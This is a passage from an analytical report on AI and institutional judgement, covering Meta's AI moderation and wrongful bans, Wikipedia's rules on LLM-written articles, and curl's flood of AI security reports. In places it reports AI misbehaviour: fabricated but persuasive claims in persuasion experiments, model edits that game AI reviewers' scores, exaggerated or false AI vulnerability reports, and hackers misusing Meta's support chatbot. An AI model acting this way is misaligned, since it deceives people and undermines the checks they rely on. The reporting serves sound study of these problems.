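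Platforms now also publish regular reports in a common format. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that these must cover automated tools and the results of appeals. The European Commission points out that people can easily compare, for example, how many decisions different platforms make about scams. But a platform with more removals may have more scams, better detection or more mistakes.

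Appeals provide some evidence about mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. The appealed decisions equal less than 2% of the number that kamanda counted in six months.

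The Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal.

### The wrongful suspensions of 2025

Meta began suspending thousands of legitimate Facebook and Instagram users in late May 2025, according to Tech Issues Today. Many were accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that by August, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC and over 36,000 had signed a petition.

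Meta has not explained what triggered the suspensions. It was under pressure from governments to protect children, and it changed its child exploitation policy three times that summer. But all three changes came after 17 July, so they cannot explain the bans in May and June. Some users suspected a faulty classifier. A 21-year-old in Texas wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend, also 21, for children in a photo of them in bikini tops.

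Even a fairly accurate classifier could cause this much trouble. If software checks three billion accounts and wrongly flags one in 50,000, it flags 60,000 innocent people. For a serious offence such as child exploitation, a company may accept that many mistakes to catch more offenders, but it then needs an appeals process that can find the mistakes.

Mistaken bans may also have spread from one account to others linked to it. In July 2025, Meta announced that it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for child safety violations and another 500,000 accounts linked to them. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reports that Charles Fossett-Lee, who owns a children's gym in California, lost the gym's accounts, a personal account and an Instagram account for the family dog. Every wrongful ban of this kind raises the total a company can publish as evidence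 that it protects children.

Meta promised to review the accounts of suspended users who appealed. TechRound reports that 19-year-old Diego Urbina had an appeal rejected within minutes. Users told the BBC that AI was handling appeals and that they could reach a person only by paying for a Meta Verified subscription. Meta did not comment on these claims.

A human reviewer did not always help. In May, Instagram banned a former teacher from London whom the BBC calls Ryan. After he spent a month appealing, a human moderator checked the case and upheld the ban, the BBC understands. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again.

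Meta restored many accounts after journalists asked about them, including those of Fossett-Lee and Urbina, which it said it had removed in error. Cases that reach journalists are not enough to work out what share of all the bans were wrong. Meta admitted a fault that affected Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. However, Arise News reported that the chair of a South Korean parliamentary committee said the company had acknowledged that it might have suspended users wrongly.

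### Independent reviews of platforms' decisions

Under the DSA, users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It decides whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. The results below are from the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) and cover April 2025 to March 2026.

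| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

These cases are not a random sample of platforms' decisions, because users chose which ones to dispute and three organisations that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left up. But the Centre often disagreed with platforms both when they removed posts and when they kept them. To solve both problems, a platform would need to get better at telling hate speech from harmless posts. Moving a classifier's threshold is not enough, because a stricter threshold catches more hate speech but also removes more harmless posts.

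In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default. Including these would raise users' success rate to 88%, but they don't show whether the original decision was right. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and platforms sometimes said they could not find it. The Centre's decisions are not binding, so a user who wins by default may still not get the account back.

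The Centre doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so people accused of child exploitation in 2025 could not get even this limited help.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, published its first ruling on an account ban in June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that Meta usually gives an account a "strike" when it breaks a rule, and disables it after a certain number of strikes. The strike count is a proxy for how dangerous or disruptive a user is. Reviewers can override the count when they find something severe enough, such as a credible threat of violence.

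In this case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The account was still below the strike limit, and Meta did not review the threats promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who had internal experts review the whole account. After she complained a second time, Meta banned it permanently. The Board agreed with the ban but noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

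Under the strike count alone, this account would have stayed online, and judgement led to the right result. But the Board criticised Meta for giving reviewers too little guidance on such bans, because different people could reach very different decisions from the same facts. It recommended more detailed criteria that still leave room for context.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. Others said they had lost their accounts after someone hacked into them.

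### Language models replace reviewers at Meta

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move more moderation to newer AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers. By June, LLMs were handling about half of the review requests that previously went to people. For some categories, Meta aims to automate at least 90% by the end of the year, according to Wallace's (2026) *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) adds that Meta could save billions of dollars a year.

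Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. In an early test on sexual solicitation, they found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These relative figures do not show how many mistakes the systems or the reviewers make. They also depend on who decided what counted as a mistake. If Meta compared both groups with its own official labels, the figures measure how well they followed its rules rather than how well they recognised harm.

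The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions and get 5% of them, or 5,000, wrong. An AI system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision would get 4.35% wrong. If it is cheap enough that the platform makes 200,000 decisions with it, that comes to 8,700 mistakes, with fewer people left to correct them.

Meta employees interviewed by the Guardian described the change much more negatively, saying that some moderation teams had lost a half or two-thirds of their staff and that AI often misses nuance in languages other than English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Meta says the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but a system can cover a language without understanding its humor. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes an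 employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. The count depends on which cases the group hears about, so better-known complaints and more elections could explain part of the rise.

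In March, Meta said people would keep a key role in appeals against account bans. That month, it flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with almost a million followers. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rejection as automated and reports that Meta later laid off people who had handled such cases. But Meta told the New York Times that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, including Hanson's. If so, these bans do not show that LLMs are worse than the systems they replaced.

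### How language models compare with earlier systems

To compare LLMs with a working moderation system, Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky. Bluesky uses software to label pornography, gore and similar images, and people to label rudeness, intolerance and threats. Two researchers judged each post independently by Bluesky's categories, and a third settled any disagreements. The researchers considered 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be violations.

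The main result is an F1 score, which combines precision, P, and recall, R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60, and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. The published precision and recall imply roughly the following numbers:

| System | Violations found, out of 27 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4, a smaller Google model | 18 | 25 |
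| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 |

The LLMs found many more violations but also flagged harmless posts, which Bluesky's system did not do in this sample. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of a flag, because a needless ban can close a business, while a needless warning on a photo is only a nuisance. Outside this sample, about 16% of the posts Bluesky's system had labelled did not break the rules, and about 35% of unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones did break them.

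Giving the models more detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised their F1 scores by up to 25%. This suggests that LLMs are good at applying a long rulebook quickly, which is what platforms had already turned moderation into. But the researchers had time to study each post, so the test does not show how the models compare with paid reviewers who have less than a minute per post.

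Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested a harder kind of decision. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the insulted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and Chance and Chang compared these judgements with the output of four general LLMs and four systems built or adapted for moderation. None of the eight reliably matched the community's judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people.

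When Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the instructions, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. That could mislead anyone who audits a system by reading its explanations, since an explanation might improve while the decision stays wrong. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that writing a policy into a model's instructions cannot fully control what the model does.

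The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are much older than the best ones now available, which may do better. But part of the difficulty would remain, because the people who judged the posts were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, and a platform often can't know this. A moderator from the same community might recognise the writer's meaning from the surrounding conversation, if the platform gave them time to read it.

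### Generated posts, mass reports and appeals

When people outside the institution use AI, it affects moderation differently than hiring or education. A cover letter was informative because it took effort to write, but a threat is just as harmful if a chatbot wrote it. Generated posts mainly create more work for moderators. They can also get past filters that detect copies of banned material, because AI can word the same claim in many ways.

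Some generated posts also imitate things people trust. In March 2026, International Media Support, an organisation that promotes independent media, complained to Appeals Centre Europe about a TikTok video of a newsreader discussing Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Someone had used AI to replace the newsreader's words. The organisation had seen many similar videos. The Centre decided the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

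User reports depend more on effort. Filling in a form takes a little time, so 50 separate reports used to suggest 50 people were concerned. If a platform automatically hides a post after enough reports, a group can silence someone by reporting together. AI can help a few people do this by making their reports look unrelated. AI can also write appeals as easily for spammers as for people whose accounts the platform removed by mistake.

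Organised reporting can also be legitimate. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 and sided with Vigilia Tech every time. Platforms cannot tell such a campaign from an attempt to silence an opponent by counting reports, so someone still has to look at the posts.

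Attackers can also exploit the automated systems. According to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. Hackers also seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York. Meta then deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents and contacted its staff, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

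Ordinary use of AI may cause false alarms too. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, according to Wallace, he said instead that Meta's automatic defences had wrongly reacted to bursts of activity from a tool that used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to read posts and profiles. Rapid activity used to be a reasonable proxy for an attack, but it will become less useful as more people let AI agents browse for them.

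### How much judgement was left to lose

Platforms had already removed much of the judgement from most routine decisions before AI took over. Meta had a rulebook, a strike count and classifiers before it brought in LLMs. The wave of wrongful suspensions began about ten months before the March 2026 announcement, and in Ryan's case a human moderator repeated the mistake. There is no good evidence that the average decision has become worse since then, and LLMs found far more violations in Bluesky's posts than the existing system did.

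The appeals process comes closest to being an empty formality. Users can still file complaints and receive decisions, but some are rejected within minutes, and Meta rarely sends an outside reviewer the content behind a suspension. This problem also began before LLMs took over half of the review requests. The LLMs could make it worse if Meta continues to cut the specialist teams that still used judgement in unusual cases, like the threats against the journalist.

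Content moderation therefore supports the claim about proxies more on the inside route than on the outside one. Meta had already reduced many decisions to rules, so it could hand half of its reviewers' work to LLMs within months. But its enormous workload or the large potential savings might have led it to automate a less rigid system too.

Automation also gives more control to the few people who set a model's instructions and thresholds. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent. Wallace reports that Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally, and that Meta denied bias and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors later told the court that Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. A human reviewer can refuse a biased instruction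 or tell a journalist about it. When an AI system moderates the content, a court has to rely largely on the company's explanation of what the system did.

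## Wikipedia and the curl bug bounty: expert judgement under heavy volume

If reliance on proxies is the main weakness, institutions should hold up better when knowledgeable people judge each submission on its merits. Wikipedia and the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, both work this way, while large platforms often leave the decision to a classifier. But expert judgement can still fail, either because the experts accept bad submissions or because they wear themselves out judging every submission correctly.

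### How Wikipedia's editors decide

Volunteers write and check Wikipedia, and they expect an article to be based on reliable published sources that readers can look up. If editors disagree about whether to keep an article, they usually discuss it for a week. An administrator, an experienced volunteer with extra powers, then decides by weighing the arguments rather than counting votes.

On the English-language Wikipedia, anyone whose account is four days old and has made ten edits can publish a new article before other editors have checked it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) ran two AI detectors on articles created in August 2024. To limit false positives, the detectors were set to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. They flagged more than 5% of the new English articles and smaller shares of those in German, French and Italian. Flagged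 articles tended to have fewer footnotes, and some promoted a business or one side of a political dispute.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used word frequencies instead and estimated the influence of LLMs at about 1% to 2% in some subject areas. Both estimates are too old to reflect the latest models.

A week of discussion is a lot of work to remove an article that took seconds to generate. In August 2025, editors agreed that administrators could delete an article without discussion if an LLM had evidently written it and nobody had reviewed it. The article must show a clear sign of this:

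- text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article"
- references to works that don't exist
- citations that have nothing to do with the subject.

Editors also keep a public list of weaker signs, such as inflated claims about a subject's importance. These are not enough for speedy deletion, because people write like that too.

The new rule saves time by using a proxy. Editors cannot see whether the author checked the article, so they treat an invented reference as evidence that the author did not. This works as long as authors are careless, but Goodhart's law applies here as well. An author can delete the chatbot's greeting and the dead links without checking any facts. Editors are then left with the hardest cases, such as a fluent article whose real sources do not quite support it, and they can find the problem only by reading the sources.

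The English Wikipedia has since restricted AI more broadly. In November 2025, it adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with an LLM. In March 2026, editors prohibited using LLMs to write or rewrite article text, except for light copyediting and translation. The ban will be hard to enforce against people who hide their use of AI, but editors no longer have to disprove an obviously generated article line by line.

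### How curl's maintainers assess security reports

Phones, cars and servers use curl, which has an estimated thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to the small team that maintains it. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that the team first decides whether there is a security problem, then grades it as low, medium, high or critical. Each confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads the project, so most of the evidence about these decisions comes from one of the people who made them.

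This can take a lot of judgement, and in one case from 2022 no simple rule would have settled the matter. A researcher found that a malicious server could make curl wait forever for data on a closed connection, keeping the processor busy. The bug was real, but any server can stall a transfer, and the bug seriously affected only applications that had set no time limit on transfers. Stenberg decided that it was an ordinary bug, and the researcher disagreed.

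From April 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. Reporters submitted their findings through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Stenberg explains that in later years a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid reporters according to the severity of the flaw. By the time the programme ended, it had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, or a little more than $1,100 each.

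### False reports that looked real

Bad reports were common before AI, but the curl team could usually dismiss them quickly. By January 2024, it had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities. Two-thirds described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug.

AI made false reports look better, so they took longer to reject. In December 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. The report was well written and proposed a fix, but the overflow didn't exist. Stenberg read the relevant code three times before asking the reporter where it was. The reporter gave several confused answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

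Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If the average was four hours, the team spent about 27 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports were genuine, and 80 hours when 5% were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

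At that point the team was receiving about two reports a week, much the same as in 2024, although eight had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. The initial problem was therefore the quality of the reports more than their number.

| Period | Reward | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | Yes | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
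| Spring 2026 | No | More than 7 a week | 15–16% |

The rate could fall to 5% only because the maintainers kept rejecting false reports, however convincing they looked, so the fall does not mean that the team was making worse decisions. They may have wrongly rejected some genuine reports, but the project publishes rejected reports too, so outsiders can look for such mistakes.

### Removing the reward

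The team first tried milder measures. According to the Linux news site LWN, the team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the false reports but didn't end them. The team also considered charging a fee that it would refund for good reports, but decided against it because handling payments would be more work and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

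The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but it cannot have been the only cause. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, and found that the number of reports those projects received had stayed level or fallen slightly.

Fewer reports arrived in February, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that some were still AI slop. The project had also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub, so the drop could have come from that move or from ending the reward. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne without bringing back the reward.

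Reports then became more numerous and more accurate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate by April. Almost all the reporters had used AI, yet the share of genuine vulnerabilities had returned to its pre-AI level. When someone asked on social media what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, saw the same improvement, which also suggests that better AI mattered more than the end of curl's reward. Removing the reward may have discouraged people hoping for easy money, but it did not keep the number of reports down for long.

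### Real flaws found with AI

AI had begun to find real flaws in curl while the false reports were still getting worse. In August 2025, a Google team sent the first report that, according to Stenberg, seemed to have used AI to identify a vulnerability accurately. That autumn, the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle produced a list of 809 possible problems. The maintainers went through all of them and fixed the 15% or so that they could confirm, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Aisle's work has since led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Stenberg credits both the tool and the skilled people who work with it.

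By mid-November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in nearly seven years of paying rewards. Most were minor. The exception was a flaw that an Anthropic researcher found in September with the company's scanner. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, although an attack would be very hard to carry out. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward. *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 24 security fixes in that release.

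AI was still much worse at deciding which bugs were vulnerabilities. In May, an analysis with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team agreed with only one. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a larger test in November, when Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
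| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found real problems in 41 cases but greatly exaggerated how serious they were. In the last case, its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. If the project had automatically accepted the scanner's reports, it would have alarmed users about dozens of harmless bugs and made curl less safe.

### When good reports exhaust the experts

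The maintainers' workload grew even as the reports improved. They can close a false report by rejecting it, but they have to fix a genuine flaw, investigate when it first appeared and explain it publicly. On one day in May 2026, the team received 18 reports, a number that would have taken two months to arrive two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife was worried about his hours.

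In *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had feared a surge of reports when it began accepting them again, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven in the first week, one of them genuine. The break carried some risk, since anyone who found a serious flaw in July would have had to wait until August for the team to look at it.

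It did not solve the problem for long, and by October the main maintainers were overloaded again. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk because he sees no way to avoid it.

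The team has also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg argues that AI tools often find combinations of settings that nobody would use, and that announcing these as vulnerabilities protects no one. The higher standard may well be an improvement, but it also means that workload has begun to influence the team's decisions, and a tired team could dismiss a vulnerability that matters.

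### What judgement protected

In both cases, experts could check a submission against something other than its wording. A curl maintainer can read the code or try to reproduce the flaw, and a Wikipedia editor can look up a source. An employer reading a cover letter had no such check. Grant panels face similar pressure from rising numbers of applications, but they cannot test whether a project will succeed. The ability to check reports may explain why curl's decisions stayed sound even though AI made reports much easier to write.

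Wikipedia's editors had the same advantage but could not check every article before it appeared, so some bad ones got through. At curl, the clearest damage was to the maintainers' time and health. Judgement could not prevent this, because the same few people had to spend time on each careful decision.

Automatic checks gave curl's maintainers some protection. As of January 2026, curl had no similar problem with pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose. About 200 automated jobs build and test each change, and the maintainers do not have to review it until it passes. Passing is only a proxy for good code, but AI cannot pass these tests with persuasive writing alone, so the maintainers only have to judge changes that at least work.

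## The cases compared

Whether an institution uses proxies or judgement does not by itself determine how fragile it is to AI. The automatic tests that protect curl's maintainers are a proxy, but AI cannot pass them by writing well. Employers on Freelancer.com read applicants' letters and decided for themselves, yet they could no longer tell from the letters who would do good work.

The table compares the main cases, including how much of its judgement each institution had replaced before 2022. The answer is "little" if someone looked at each case and decided freely, "partly" if people assessed each case but a score largely settled the decision, and "mostly" if a rule or a program decided nearly everything.

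| Case | What it measured | Judgement replaced before 2022 | Did anyone watch the work? | What AI changed | Response | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer.com | Tailored letters | Little | No | Letters stopped predicting good work | Employers trusted letters less within a month | Able workers, newcomers |
| Teaching charity in Ghana | Essay grades | Partly | Only at the assessment day | GPT-4 ranked applicants better than people did | None needed | Applicants marked down for using AI |
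| Course grades | Coursework and exams | Partly | About half of it | Grades rose slightly | Little change because of AI | Students who do their own work |
| ALEKS without a proctor | Test score | Mostly | No | Scores rose on word problems | None reported | Colleges that trust the scores |
| ALEKS with a proctor | Test score | Mostly | Yes | Scores fell, probably because students knew less | None needed | Students who learnt less |
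| Princeton exams | Exam score | Partly | Only other students | Cheating became easier | Proctors returned in 2026 | Honest students |
| Marie Curie fellowships | Experts' scores | Partly | No | Applications doubled in two years, partly for other reasons | No clear repair | Applicants |
| NIH | Experts' scores | Partly | No | AI use went with slightly more success | Ended paylines in 2026 | Unclear |
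| NSF | Experts' advice | Little | No | No detectable change in success | More discretion, for other reasons | Unclear |
| Meta | Broken rules | Mostly | Does not apply | AI took over half of review requests | Restored some accounts | Wrongly banned users |
| Wikipedia | Reliable sources | Little | No, but editors can check sources | Some poor articles got through | Faster deletion, then a ban | Volunteers, readers |
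| curl | Real security flaws | Little | No, but maintainers can test the code | False reports, then many real ones | Ended rewards, took a month off | Maintainers |

### Reliance on proxies

The institutions that had replaced most of their judgement with proxies did not suffer most when students and applicants began using AI, so reliance on proxies is not the main weakness. ALEKS used the same kind of score with and without a proctor, but only the unproctored scores became misleading. Employers on Freelancer.com had replaced little of their judgement and still lost most of the information in applicants' letters.

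The contrast between the NIH and NSF gives some support to the claim, because AI use was associated with more success only at the NIH, where scores counted for more. But that difference could be due to chance, and good presentation can still help a proposal at the NSF despite the agency's discretion. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024) found that promotional wording was linked to success at both agencies and at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The wording was also linked to how innovative a project seemed and how often other researchers were likely to cite it, so reviewers who liked these proposals were not necessarily wrong.

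There is little evidence that proxies are the main cause of the trouble on the outside route. They may still prolong it, because an institution has to rewrite its rules before it can stop relying on a measure.

### Unsupervised work

Lack of supervision explains more of the table than reliance on proxies does. The two explanations predict different results for invigilated exams and for an editor choosing among strangers' essays. The proctored ALEKS test, which resembles the exams, held up. Cover letters on Freelancer.com, where hiring resembles the editor's choice, did not. We would expect both results if unsupervised work is the weakness. The Texas university's results also fit this explanation, since A's rose in AI-exposed courses and rose more where homework counted for more of the grade.

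However, curl's security reports and the Ghanaian charity's essays were also unsupervised, and both remained useful. Curl's maintainers could test the reports, and the essays may have contained other useful information, such as an applicant's experience. The institutions most at risk therefore seem to be those that used writing mainly as a sign of effort and could not check its content. This narrower explanation is based on these cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

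Michigan's grades fit the pattern less well, because unsupervised work did not detectably weaken their link with SAT scores. The supervised part of the grade may have limited the damage, but the result is still a reason not to assume that all unsupervised work has lost its value.

### The number of submissions

The trouble began without a clear rise in submissions on Freelancer.com, in the Texas courses and at curl.

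High volume did its clearest damage at curl after the reports had improved, by exhausting the people who assessed them. It may also be making grant panels less accurate, but nobody has measured this. High volume is therefore best seen as a separate danger, greatest for institutions that give each case careful attention.

AI also leads institutions to adopt proxies, such as Wikipedia's rule on invented references and the ERC's limits on reapplying. This makes the claim harder to test, because a survey in 2026 might find that the institutions in most trouble rely most on proxies even if they adopted those proxies because of the trouble.

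### Slow feedback

Employers on Freelancer.com learn quickly whether a job went well, and they soon became more sceptical of cover letters. But they did not find a good replacement for them, perhaps because lower bids offset the loss from hiring less able workers, as in Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

Meta also gets feedback quickly, because users appeal within days of a ban, yet many wrongly banned users got their accounts back only after a journalist asked about them. Princeton knew much less about how accurate its exam scores were, but it brought back proctors because staff and students could see the problem.

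The speed of feedback therefore explains only part of how institutions respond. Whether the people harmed can change the rules also seems to matter. Maintainers at curl could close their inbox for a month and Princeton's faculty could vote, but skilled freelancers and banned Instagram users had no such power.

### Written rules and the inside route

The cases support the claim better when the institution itself uses AI. Written criteria made it easier for both Meta and the charity in Ghana to replace their assessors with AI.

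Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a theory of why this happens. They argue that the important division is now between work that people can measure and work that they cannot, rather than between routine and non-routine work. AI can learn to do any work with a clear measure of success, however much training that work used to require. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who write down what they know provide the material to train their replacements. By this reasoning, a funder that asks its best reviewers to explain every score in detail is also making them easier to replace.

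The theory is plausible, but discretion does not always keep AI out. Reviewers for the ICLR conference could use their own judgement, yet AI wrote about a fifth of their reviews. Unlike Meta, which chose to automate its decisions, individual reviewers can let AI judge for them without telling anyone. A heavy workload could explain both cases, and no study has compared how quickly otherwise similar institutions automate.

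Once AI does the scoring, applicants can also use AI to find out what raises their scores. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial edits by a model raised the overall score from AI reviewers for 36% of papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI than to matched papers written by people. Two human annotators then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of AI. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%. People and AI probably disagree less about pairs with smaller gaps. Even so, an institution that automates its assessment because it receives too much AI-written work may make that work more successful.

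### Can AI persuade good judges?

If proxies are easy to automate, leaving more decisions to human judgement may not solve the problem, because AI can also influence people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this influence in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers, and the best could win cash bonuses.

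In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points further than the neutral conversation did. Elite debaters moved them 6.0 points less than AI did, and coaching, which included practice against the AI, reduced that gap to 4.1 points. In the third experiment, canvassers moved opinions 5.9 points less than AI did. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

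AI seems to have won by saying more, making about 37 factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing when their partner made things up. The effects also faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

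Trained assessors would probably be affected less than the participants, who were members of the public giving opinions on questions with no agreed answer, with nothing depending on what they said. An assessor compares many cases, may have to defend a decision and usually reads a fixed document instead of chatting with its author. A page limit also restricts how many claims an applicant can make, much as the limits on the AI did. But the fading of the effect would not help after a decision has been made, because a funder won't take back a grant if its reviewers have become less enthusiastic six months later.

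Bank complaints offer evidence from decisions with real consequences. Americans can complain about a financial company through a federal regulator, and the company then decides whether to offer money or some other relief. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied 1.1 million of these complaints in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*. After ChatGPT's release, companies offered relief for 49.3% of complaints that were probably written with AI and 39.9% of those that probably were not. They estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that local internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home affected relief only by changing who used AI. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT's release.

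A group of 303 people with experience in finance then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited scored 0.32 points higher, although the facts were the same. Among members of the public, the difference was 0.31 points. In an earlier pilot, complaints that had won money from real companies scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not. The editing therefore raised scores by more than half the gap between successful and unsuccessful complaints.

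This suggests that experienced readers respond to presentation as well as facts. It doesn't mean that companies now make worse decisions. The people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, perhaps because they struggled to explain a fair complaint.

Assessors may also trust AI too much when it advises them directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. They could all see the mammograms, so being able to check a suggestion is not enough if people don't check carefully. The experiment was designed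 to mislead them, with ten correct suggestions to build trust before any wrong ones.

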